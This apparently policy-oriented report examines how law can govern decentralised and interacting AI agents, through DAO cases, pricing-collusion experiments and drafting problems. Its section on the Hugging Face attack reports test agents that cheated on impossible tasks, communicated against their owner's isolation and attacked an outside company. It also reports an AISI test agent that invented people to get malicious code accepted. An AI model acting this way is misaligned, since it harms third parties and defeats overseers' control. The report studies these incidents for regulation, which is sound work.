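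The defendant in *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* was a "decentralised autonomous organisation" (DAO), whose members vote with tokens on how to run a piece of software. Its two founders had offered risky cryptocurrency trades without registering with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American financial regulator. In 2021 they transferred control of the software to the DAO, and one of them told members that when regulators asked the founders to comply, the founders would be unable to.

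The CFTC sued anyway and delivered the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website. A federal court in California held that the token holders formed an unincorporated association, which can be sued, as a club or trade union can. It also told the CFTC to serve an identifiable token holder, so the CFTC served the two founders. In June 2023 the court fined the DAO $643,542 and ordered it to take down its website. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, so the ruling is weaker authority than one made after both sides had argued their case.

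In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), another federal judge in California considered whether members of a DAO could be personally liable. An investor who had lost money argued that the DAO was a partnership, which would make each partner liable for its debts. The judge let the claim proceed against three investment firms that had allegedly helped to run the DAO, but dismissed it against a fourth because the investor hadn't described a similar role for that firm. The ruling didn't decide whether the three firms were liable, but it is a warning to wealthy participants in any supposedly ownerless network that they could be sued over its debts.

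*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) had the opposite outcome. After North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash, software that mixes users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't tell who paid whom, the Treasury imposed sanctions on it. The law allowed the Treasury to block foreigners' "property". A federal appeals court held that the unchangeable parts of Tornado Cash weren't property, because nobody could own them or keep anyone else from using them. The court left Congress to decide whether to extend the law to cover such software, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

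Prosecutors still pursued the people behind the software. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

Developers sometimes win in court. In another New York case, fraudsters had sold worthless tokens on Uniswap, an exchange that runs on a blockchain. In 2023 the judge dismissed a suit against the company that developed the exchange, comparing the claim to suing the developer of a self-driving car because somebody used the car to rob a bank. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the federal claims in 2025. The comparison would help an AI developer whose model did exactly what a criminal asked. It would help much less if an AI agent had chosen the harmful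 step itself, because California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing, as a defence, that the AI acted autonomously.

In all these cases, the courts found it easier to act against people than against code. AI models should usually be easier for courts to deal with than Tornado Cash. A program on a blockchain runs on thousands of computers, and no single operator can remove it. A copy of an open-weight model normally runs on machines that somebody owns or rents, and a court can order that person to switch them off. Goertzel's planned network would be closer to Tornado Cash if its participants really couldn't stop or change it.

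### The remaining points of control

A regulator who can't inspect or stop a whole system can still put duties on the businesses and people it depends on, starting with chip suppliers. A few companies design most AI chips, and a law could require them and their dealers to record who buys large quantities. These records would help regulators find a new cluster of thousands of chips, but not trace chips already sold. The 2,900 chips in the example are about 0.02% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, so a buyer could probably assemble them from many small second-hand purchases.

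Cloud companies know who pays for their servers and roughly how much computation each customer uses. They could check the identity of customers who rent enough for a large training run, and close the accounts of those who refuse. This would also cover many people who run open-weight models, because the strongest models need more hardware than most people have at home. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match frontier models within a year of their release, so these checks may cover fewer of those people over time.

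Payment services matter when contributors or agents want ordinary money. Participants in Covenant-72B earned rewards through the Bittensor blockchain and would usually need an exchange to turn them into dollars. Governments already require many exchanges to identify their customers. But unpaid volunteers wouldn't need an exchange, and neither would an agent that does damage without buying anything.

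The law can regulate developers most effectively before they release a model. Pluralis, Covenant AI and the makers of the main open-weight models are all known organisations, so a government with authority over them could require tests before release.

Many users are also easy to identify, because they are hospitals, banks, shops and public bodies with licences or contracts to lose. Requiring them to keep records would cover most ordinary commercial uses of AI, including cases where a firm runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

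None of these measures would cover an anonymous person who runs a downloaded model on their own computer and buys nothing. Police might find that person after an attack, but a regulator couldn't count on preventing the attack. Governments can use the months before open-weight models catch up to make such attacks less likely to succeed. In the Firefox case, for example, the danger came from the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, which software companies can shorten without knowing who the attackers are.

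## Whether systems that are safe alone stay safe together

Knowing who trains, sells and runs AI helps a regulator most when one system is at fault. The case for regulating exchanges between agents depends on the assumption that systems that each pass inspection can still do harm together. If that rarely happens, legislators could concentrate on testing models one at a time.

A good test would compare the same agents alone and together. If an agent behaves well alone, harm appears when others join it, and the harm stops when they can no longer affect one another, then the interaction probably caused the harm. If the agent also misbehaves alone, a thousand copies may do a thousand times the damage, but the developer could have found the fault by testing one. Few studies make the whole comparison, and experiments on prices come closest.

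### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high by reacting to one another, without any agreement or message. In a market that economists often use for experiments on collusion, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and the competitive price is 1.47. When both firms charge that price, neither can gain by changing its price alone, and each earns about 22 per round. If one owner controlled both firms, it would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 per round from each.

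When both firms charge 1.92, each is tempted to undercut the other. A firm that cut its price to 1.65 would sell 63 units instead of 37 and earn about 41, while its rival's profit would fall to about 20. But if the rival responds and both prices end up at 1.47, the first firm has gained about 7 once and earns about 11 less in every later round than it did at 1.92. Two firms that expect this may both keep their prices high.

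Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple programs can learn to do the same. Their programs used Q-learning, a method that tries different actions, estimates what each one earns in each situation, and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. After enough rounds, the programs charged more than the competitive price. They answered a price cut with cuts of their own, then gradually raised prices again over several rounds. Critics doubted that firms would use such programs, because the programs need long and costly training and competitors can exploit them.

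Language models avoid the training problem because a firm can give one a few sentences of instructions and let it set prices immediately. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the market described above. In each round, each agent saw both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the competitor also being a program.

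Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, each in 21 runs of 300 rounds. One version included the fact that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Prices in those runs still averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about 15% above the competitive level. The other version only repeated that profit was the goal, and led to higher prices, sometimes above 1.92. A firm could easily choose the second wording without intending to raise prices.

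In February 2026 the researchers used the second version to repeat the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Over 21 runs the average price was still 22% above the competitive level, at 1.79, and the median was 1.72.

The agents' notes suggest why. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's plans in an early round with a sentence about avoiding price wars, then reran the simulation from that round. The agent set substantially higher prices. This experiment is better evidence than the notes alone, because a model's written reasons may not be its real ones.

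When GPT-4 ran a firm with no competitor, it found close to the most profitable price in all three runs, so the high prices also weren't simply mistakes. Seeking profit is normally harmless to customers if competitors do the same and undercut one another. Here, customers were harmed because two profit-seeking agents each learned not to undercut the other.

### When prices stay competitive

Other experiments suggest that these high prices are fragile. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used agents built on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 and varied one feature of the market at a time. A "patient" agent was instructed to maximise profit over a long period, while a "short-sighted" one mainly pursued immediate profit.

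| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, on a larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
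| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A comparison of the first two rows shows that the same model priced competitively when its instructions made it short-sighted, so the high prices depended on what the agents expected to gain by not undercutting each other. The rows with mismatched agents suggest that collusion needs sellers with similar goals who can see each other's actions. A regulator might therefore achieve more by restricting the data that competitors share than by banning a particular model.

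Variety doesn't always help, however. Agents on larger and smaller models kept prices almost as high as identical agents did, because the larger model set a price and the smaller one followed. Adding competitors doesn't fully solve the problem either. Prices rose further above the competitive level with three sellers than with two, and came close to it only with five, which is more sellers than many local markets have.

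In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. They first paired seven kinds of ordinary learning program in all 28 possible ways. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 markets had settled near the competitive price. This favourable result is a reason not to assume that any two pricing programs will collude.

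Language models charged customers higher or lower prices depending on how the researchers set them up. Agents that chose a new price every round and saw the full history of their rival's prices kept prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of past results and chose how often to use each price every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive level. When Bichler and colleagues mixed different kinds of agent, one sometimes posted a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both still charged more than their costs. An auditor who examined only the model and its instructions would miss these differences.

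A third experiment, *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026), simulated companies that sell access to AI models and whose costs suddenly fall. It mainly tested, as planned in advance, whether the age of sellers' information about rivals' prices and how often sellers change their prices combine to affect customers' welfare. The combined effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Customers were still worse off on average than under competitive pricing, but the paper does not claim to have proved strategic collusion.

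These experiments show that language models can keep prices high without being told to collude, and that fairly ordinary changes can stop them. The experiments can't show how often this happens in real shops, where new competitors enter, costs change and customers complain. The question is becoming practical, because Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use generative AI for pricing, according to Fish and colleagues.

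### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market concerns older pricing software, which became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between the price they charge for fuel and what they pay for it.

There is no public list of which stations bought the software or when, so the researchers inferred the dates from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread. A station might change its pricing for another reason, such as a new manager, so some of the inferred dates are probably wrong.

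Stations that buy software may also differ from those that don't. A station that expects less competition might raise its prices and buy software at the same time, without either causing the other. To reduce this problem, the researchers used decisions by each brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, because a decision made for hundreds of stations is less likely to reflect conditions at any one of them. The method relies on the assumption that headquarters didn't make other changes at the same time that raised margins.

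In a 2020 working paper, Assad and her co-authors estimated that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only where a station had competitors. The most informative markets were those with exactly two stations:

| Who adopted the software | Change in the market's margins |
|---|---|
| Neither station | Baseline |
| One station | No change |
| Both stations | 28% increase |

Margins rose only when both competitors in a pair had the software. If it had merely helped stations predict demand, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors and at stations that were the only adopter in a pair. The software therefore cost customers money only when it competed with another program rather than a human, which is about as close to the definition of emergent harm as the evidence gets. The 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues also found higher margins only at stations with competitors, and Keppo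 and colleagues describe the published version as finding an increase only when all local competitors adopted.

A 28% increase in a station's margin adds only a little to the price at the pump. If a station earned 8 cents a litre, its margin would grow by about 2 cents, which would add a little over a euro to the cost of a 50-litre tank. That hardly matters to one driver, but the total across a country could be large.

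The study can't show exactly how the programs kept margins up. They may have learned that undercutting is unprofitable, or their suppliers may have designed them to follow competitors' prices. It also doesn't show what language models would do in the same market. But it examined real businesses and their customers, so the result isn't an artefact of a simulation.

### Simulated fisheries and marketplaces

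Agents can also harm one another by using up something they share. Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever is left at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 tonnes remain and grow back to 100, so they can continue indefinitely. If each takes 12 tonnes, a fifth more, the stock falls to 80 tonnes at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third. The fishery then collapses, because the agents try to take 60 tonnes.

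*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) reports that language-model agents have depleted simulated fisheries, pastures and water supplies. This is one sentence in an opinion article and comes without figures, so it is evidence that such collapses can happen but not of how often they do. It also doesn't show whether a single agent would deplete a fishery it had to itself. An agent that did so would be bad at planning, and its developer could discover that by testing it alone. The interaction would be the problem if the agent managed the fishery well alone and overfished only when sharing it with others.

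Pierucci and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models divided markets between them, each specialising in different goods, although they couldn't communicate. They also describe research in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of customers' AI agents. Each strategy made the other more effective, and customers lost out without any agreement between the platform and the sellers.

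Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source environment for studying problems like these. Its agents, some representing invented customers and others invented businesses, search for one another, ask questions, negotiate and make purchases. Researchers can measure how much each side gains and how easily somebody can manipulate the agents.

A simulated market of this kind can show how a fault that seems small in one agent affects everyone. Suppose customers' agents tend to accept the first reasonable offer. Across a market, this could reward the businesses that reply fastest, whatever the quality of their goods, and drive out better but slower ones. Someone testing one customer's agent with three offers could see the same fault, but might dismiss it as a minor lack of thoroughness.

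### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation, but many found one another and about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined the agents' messages to one another and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

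Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another through a system they all used. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that METR chose at random, nine had received work that originated with that agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

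The attack grew out of this search for a way to cheat, as the agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about how OpenAI was scoring the test. After one agent shared a way in and another confirmed that it worked, hundreds joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for at least four hours, more than 90% took part. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of the findings posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

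Much of this effort rested on a mistake. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the answers the test required, but they believed that a checker would reject answers obtained this way. According to METR, OpenAI doesn't appear to have set up such a check. An isolated agent with the same belief would have wasted only its own time, but on the message board the belief helped direct the work of hundreds of agents.

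All the agents belonged to OpenAI, which could set their goals, restrict their permissions and switch them off. Most of the activity came from a single internal model, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes only about 5% of it to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Reid and colleagues call this kind of arrangement singular governance. OpenAI had already decided that these agents shouldn't communicate, but they did. This counts against the argument, made by supporters of a single AGI project, that one owner could settle interactions by giving an instruction. An owner's authority prevents unplanned coordination only if the owner notices it in time or has isolated the agents properly.

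Central ownership made the investigation easier, because one company could hand over the messages and the agents' reasoning, whereas 1,200 separate owners would each have had to agree. However, the same company decided what the investigators could study. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives a slightly longer official period, starting on 26 June, but nearly all its evidence is from those seven days. OpenAI has said that agents used unauthorised message boards during training from May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July, but the investigators examined neither activity.

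METR also acknowledges that a small part of the agents' activity was missing from the records, and that there was so much material that the investigators relied heavily on AI systems to read it, which often made mistakes. The investigators say that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some decisions about wording and redactions. The main numbers are probably about right, but an investigator with legal powers and no need for the company's goodwill could have looked further.

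A smaller incident affected people outside the industry more directly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test 122 times in July. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, identifies 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to persuade a volunteer-run software project to accept malicious code, but the human maintainer refused.

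### Simplified models and repeated faults

A sceptic can explain much of this evidence without assuming emergent harm, and may object that the simulations leave out most of what disciplines real markets. Keppo and colleagues' experiments had at most five sellers. Aiersilan and Savitt used between five and ten mostly scripted agents and judged exchanges by a formula whose weights they chose themselves. Researchers who search many artificial markets for problems will also probably find some.

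The simplicity of these markets also limits what the reassuring results can show. Bichler and colleagues' 25 competitive markets are just as artificial as the collusive ones. So are the small tests in which Aiersilan and Savitt found that language models' safety training held up against instructions to behave badly. Simulations are better at identifying what makes harm more or less likely than at measuring how common it is.

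The other objection is that many apparent group failures are the same fault repeated in many individual agents. The attack on Hugging Face partly fits this description. Many of the agents were trying to cheat before they met any others, so they weren't safe alone. If every agent had refused to attack an outside company, as at least one did, the attack wouldn't have happened. OpenAI could have tested for both faults by giving a single agent an impossible task and an opportunity to break the rules.

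METR's figures can't show how much the group added to those faults. The investigators studied only agents that used the message board, many of which had reached it while looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR has no comparable figures for the many that didn't use the board. The 90% that joined the attack might have been willing to attack somebody even without the group.

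Repetition explains only part of the July incident. If 10,000 isolated agents each had a 0.1% chance of attacking an outside company, about ten would do so, and each would have to find its own way in. In July, hundreds used what one agent had discovered. METR judges that the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone, and some of the group's experiments needed one agent to sacrifice its task while others watched the result. The incident is therefore good evidence that communication can turn individual faults into a much larger attack, but not that well-behaved agents become dangerous when they interact.

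The AISI incident is even weaker evidence that systems that are safe alone can become unsafe together. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's persistent effort, which would have been just as alarming if it had been the only agent. Interaction played a small part, in that later agents found and used accounts and instructions that this agent had left behind.

The agents in the simulated fisheries may just have been bad at planning, so those simulations don't yet answer the objection. The pricing experiments answer it better, because their agents were competent when they had no competitor, and the same model priced competitively or collusively depending on the goals and information that it and its competitor had. The pricing experiments don't measure how much language models affect the prices real customers pay.

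Neither objection applies to the petrol study, which is based on real sales and found that one station's software had no measurable effect on margins until its competitor adopted software too. An inspector who tested either program alone might have found nothing to correct. The researchers detected the harm from prices and margins across the whole market, without seeing the software or knowing for certain which stations used it. A competition authority could look for similar changes in other markets where it can collect prices and costs.

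## Why rules for interaction are hard to write

A competition authority that found the German pattern in another market could still act only if somebody had broken a rule. One panellist in the Millennium Project's survey thought rules for AI interactions would be hard to put into law, but didn't explain why. Drafting some clauses and looking for ways they fail makes the reasons clearer.

### Two sellers who never agree

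Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 10. In each round, 100 buyers will each pay up to 20 for one unit. They go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. At a price of 20, each seller serves 50 buyers and earns 50 × (20 − 10) = 500. If one seller cuts its price to 19, it serves all 100 buyers and earns 100 × 9 = 900. Its rival then matches the cut, and from then on each earns 50 × 9 = 450. The seller that cut its price first gains 400 once and loses 50 in every later round, so its gain is gone after eight more rounds.

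The length of a round depends on how fast the rival reacts. Suppose the 100 buyers arrive over a day. If the rival checks prices once a day, the seller that cuts its price gains 400 and stays ahead for about another week. If the rival's software matches the cut within a minute, the seller gains about 0.28, loses it in eight minutes, and then keeps losing 50 a day. When matching is this fast, neither seller cuts its price unless it expects to leave the market almost immediately. Buyers therefore pay 20 for something that would sell for little more than 10 under strong competition.

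A law against agreeing on prices wouldn't cover these sellers, because they haven't agreed on anything. Each has worked out separately that cutting its price wouldn't raise its profit. A ban on telling software to keep prices high would also miss them, because Fish and colleagues' pricing agents kept prices high under instructions that mentioned only profit.

A rule that "no seller shall match a rival's price" is meant to remove the threat that discourages price cuts, but it would also forbid ordinary competition. If one seller found a cheaper way to make the product and cut its price to 12, the other would have to lose all its customers or charge 11.99. The rule allows a price of 11.99, even though the threat of being undercut discourages price cuts as the threat of being matched does.

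A price control such as "No seller shall charge more than 12" would work here, but only because the drafter knows that the product costs 10. If the cost rose to 13, both sellers would stop selling. The legislature would also need to set a cap for every product and revise it whenever costs changed.

### Which agent the rule binds

Suppose a law limits each AI agent to 100 orders a day. A firm that wants to place 1,000 orders a day can run ten copies of its agent. A limit on each employee would be harder to evade this way, because hiring nine more people costs far more than copying software.

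Penalties aimed at agents fail because owners can replace the agents. If an agent is suspended for 30 days, its owner can delete it and start another with the same model, instructions and memory. Owners can also merge agents. If an owner combines two agents that have one warning each, the law has to specify whether the new agent has two warnings, one or none. Pierucci and colleagues cite a review that lists "identity fluidity" among the open problems in preventing collusion between agents.

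A better clause would limit the combined orders of all of a firm's agents. Firms can split too, but lawmakers already know how to deal with subsidiaries, and the American frontier laws count the revenue of a developer's affiliates. The limit would have to vary with the firm's size, since a large hospital needs more supplies than a village clinic. The regulator would also need a reliable way to connect each agent to its owner.

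### Harm that no single act causes

A rule such as "No AI agent shall cause a shortage of a medicine" is hard to apply when many agents contribute to the shortage. In the example of the hospitals and the scarce drug, suppose 50 hospitals normally order 10 boxes each a week and the wholesaler has 550. If every agent orders 12, the total is 600 and the drug runs out. If one hospital had ordered its usual 10, the total would still have been 598, so each hospital can truthfully argue that the shortage would have happened without its extra boxes.

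A limit of 11 boxes per hospital would have prevented the shortage, since the 50 hospitals could then have bought at most 550 boxes. But whoever sets the limit has to know the wholesaler's stock and the number of hospitals, and the right limit may change every week. A hospital with an outbreak would need an exemption. The drafter would have to limit an act that is usually harmless instead of banning the harm itself.

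Information can combine in the same way. Suppose the law forbids agents to reveal who has a disease. One agent discloses that a clinic's only patient on Tuesday had diabetes, and another discloses that a particular woman visited the clinic that day. Neither message alone reveals her illness, but anyone who sees both can infer it. Pierucci and colleagues argue that controls therefore have to be based on the history of what several agents have disclosed, not just on single messages.

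A broader ban on agents sharing information would prevent some of this harm, but it would also stop useful cooperation. A message warning other agents about a fraudster may be very similar to one warning them about a price cut.

### Stopping agents in time

A drafter might write that "a person shall halt the agents when their trading becomes harmful". If the agents make 100 trades a second and the person needs two minutes to notice and react, the agents will make 12,000 trades before they are halted. Requiring a person to approve every trade would solve this, but it would remove most of the benefit of using agents.

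The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that this leaves the hardest questions open, including who may stop the system, on what evidence, and who is responsible if nobody does. Stopping an AI agent's activity at one point may also leave it running elsewhere. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face stopped an attack on its systems without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later.

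A sudden stop can also do damage. If an agent has cancelled an order with one supplier but hasn't yet placed it with another, halting it may leave a hospital without supplies. The law therefore needs to define a safe state and provide for restarting the system. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the US, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop systems in only seven. None fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, and when operation may resume.

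Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, cases of economic harm mostly lacked a legal or institutional element, such as the authority to order the stop, while cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical ability to carry it out. Language models make mistakes in this kind of classification, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that a legal power to stop agents won't be enough unless somebody also builds the means to do it.

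### Whose law applies

A law that applies to "dealings between AI agents in Illinois" has to define which dealings are in Illinois. An Illinois retailer's agent, running on a server in Ireland, might buy from a German company's agent on a server in Singapore. If the location of the servers decides which law applies, firms can choose their law by moving the software. If the location of the owners decides, two laws apply, and they may conflict. One might require both firms to keep full records for five years, while the other requires them to delete personal data once the sale is complete. If the location of the harm decides, the firms may not know in advance which laws they have to obey.

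The most practical approach is probably to make each firm obey the law wherever it does business. However, a rule about exchanges would then bind only one firm if the other's country had no such rule. Privacy laws can also stop the two firms from pooling their records, which Pierucci and colleagues mention as an obstacle to detecting collusion across organisations.

If a law restricts a group of users that a company can't identify, the company may cut off everyone. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. According to Perez, Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It had restored access worldwide by 1 July. An agent would be even harder to classify, because its owner, its operator and the person giving it instructions might all have different nationalities.

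### Records that people can read

Suppose a law requires firms to record every exchange between their agents "in a form that people can understand". In the example of the two sellers, the record would be a long column of 20s. Anyone could read it, but they couldn't tell from it why neither seller had cut its price.

Other records may be impossible to read. Reid and colleagues list several concerns about groups of agents, including that their communication may drift beyond what people can follow. The law could require plain English, but a firm might comply by having another model translate the messages, and the translation could omit something important. There may also be too much to read. At one minute each, one person would need about 29 working weeks to read the 70,000 messages and files from the July attack.

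Careful readers can miss mistakes even in short, clear records. *Catala* (2021) describes a programming language for writing laws as code, which its designers tested on French lawyers. After a two-hour course, the lawyers read a piece of American tax law in code that contained a deliberate mistake. Seven thought they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of those seven spotted the mistake. The designers found this encouraging after so little training, and the lawyers didn't know American tax law. But people who inspect agents' records will often face unfamiliar systems too.

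### Rules, standards and incomplete contracts

Legal theorists studied many of these problems long before anyone used AI agents. Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules versus Standards* treats the choice between rules and standards largely as a question of cost. A rule costs more to write, because somebody has to work out the right conduct in advance. A standard costs more to apply, because people have to predict what a court will decide and the court has to decide it. Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and $100 per case to apply, while a standard costs $50,000 to write and $2,000 per case to apply. The rule costs $950,000 more to write but saves $1,900 per case, so it is cheaper overall for more than 500 cases.

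Agents may repeat the same kind of exchange millions of times, which favours rules. An agent can also check a number instantly, whereas a court may take years to decide what was reasonable. But a rule has to last long enough to repay the cost of writing it. If new models make it obsolete every year, it must apply to more than 500 cases a year to repay that cost. On this calculation, a rule against a disaster that happens once in several decades may never be worth writing, although preventing the disaster could justify it.

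The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why well-written rules still leave doubtful cases. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover a child's toy car. Hart called this "open texture". He thought it was unavoidable because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in cases they have never imagined.

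The word "agree" also has open texture. It clearly covers two managers who fix a price by telephone, but it is much less clear whether it covers two programs that have each learned how the other will respond. The dictionary definition doesn't settle the question, so legislators have to decide whether they object to secret deals or to high prices. Legislators could often avoid that choice when people set prices.

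*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies a similar idea to the goals people give AI systems. Nearly all contracts are what economists call incomplete, meaning they don't settle what to do in every situation. A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention it, because law and custom cover what the contract leaves out. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to be able to draw on the same norms.

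Interactions make these gaps harder to fill. A retailer and a supplier can each instruct their own agent carefully, but neither set of instructions covers everything the two agents might do together. The customers who pay higher prices or go without a medicine had no part in writing those instructions. A statute could protect them, but its drafters would have to foresee combinations of actions that neither firm planned.

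### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

A speed limit is about as precise as a legal rule can be. For the paper *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay and three colleagues asked 52 programmers to turn one into code. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, a sensor recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute. Each programmer, working alone, then wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets.

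The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The researchers asked one group to follow the letter of the law. They also wrote a detailed specification, had a lawyer and a computer scientist check it, and gave it to some of the other students.

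The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. If a sensor takes a reading every second, a program that issues a ticket for each one would issue 600 for ten minutes of speeding. The programmers all had the same data on the car's speed and the limits, but their programs differed because the law didn't specify whether to allow a small excess, or whether a long stretch of speeding was one offence or many. Hills pushed the car over the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control exactly at the limit.

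Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that only one of the programmers, when asked, was willing to drive under her own program, and only if she could build in an exemption for herself.

These students had no legal training, and an official program would go through more checks. However, legal training may not remove the variation. Escher et al. (2022), in *Cod(e)ifying The Law*, gave legal and programming experts a similar task, and their preliminary results also varied considerably. Shay and her colleagues thought that a good specification and rigorous testing could reduce such variation.

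The same four researchers later argued in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) that exact enforcement can change a law even when its wording stays the same. They point out that legislators write many laws expecting officials to be lenient sometimes. Red-light cameras, for example, often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of baseball's automated strike zone, likewise found a deliberate gap between a clearly written rule and the technology that enforces it.

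A limit on agents' messages would raise the same questions. Suppose an agent may send no more than 100 messages a second, and it sends 150 in half a second. The agent breaks the limit if the one-second count starts with its first message. But if the counter restarts at each new second on the clock, and the burst falls evenly across two seconds, the counter records 75 messages in each and no violation.

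### A written ban and monitored penalties

Even if everyone encodes a rule the same way, AI agents may not obey it. Pierucci and colleagues tested this in a simulated Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

In an experiment, two firms run by language models could each make two products, or collude by dividing the market so that each concentrated on one. The researchers paired each of three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with itself and with each of the others, and ran each of the six combinations 15 times under each of three arrangements.

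The first arrangement had no rule. In the second, each agent's instructions banned collusion, market division and restricting output to raise prices. In the third, a program monitored the market for signs of collusion, such as high concentration, and applied a governance graph of warnings, fines and suspensions. The fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200.

| Result | No rule | Written ban | Monitored penalties |
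|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and two GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it. The penalties reduced the collusion score in all six combinations. They seem to have worked mostly by correcting firms rather than deterring them from the start, since the monitor acted in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines.

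This is good evidence that forbidding collusion in an agent's instructions may not be enough to prevent it. It is weaker evidence about laws, because the written ban carried no penalty. The text containing the ban also told each agent to maximise its firm's profit, which may have encouraged collusion. The researchers adjusted the penalties in trial runs in the same market before the main experiment, but kept the text of the ban fixed.

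The collusion score may also exaggerate the benefit to customers. It measures how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each product's market was, and the monitor punished firms for the same two things. An agent could improve its score by making more of its second product without reducing prices much. Total profit fell by about 16%, which suggests customers may have gained, but the researchers attribute the fall partly to the fines. They also warn that agents may learn to game fixed limits.

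### Publishing the limit or keeping it secret

In the Cournot experiment, a firm could regain good standing only if market concentration was 0.65 or lower. Concentration was measured as the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares, so it is 0.5 when two firms share a market equally and 1 when one firm has all of it. Two firms that knew the limit could split each product 77% to 23%, for a concentration of 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.646, and pass this part of the test with the market still mostly divided.

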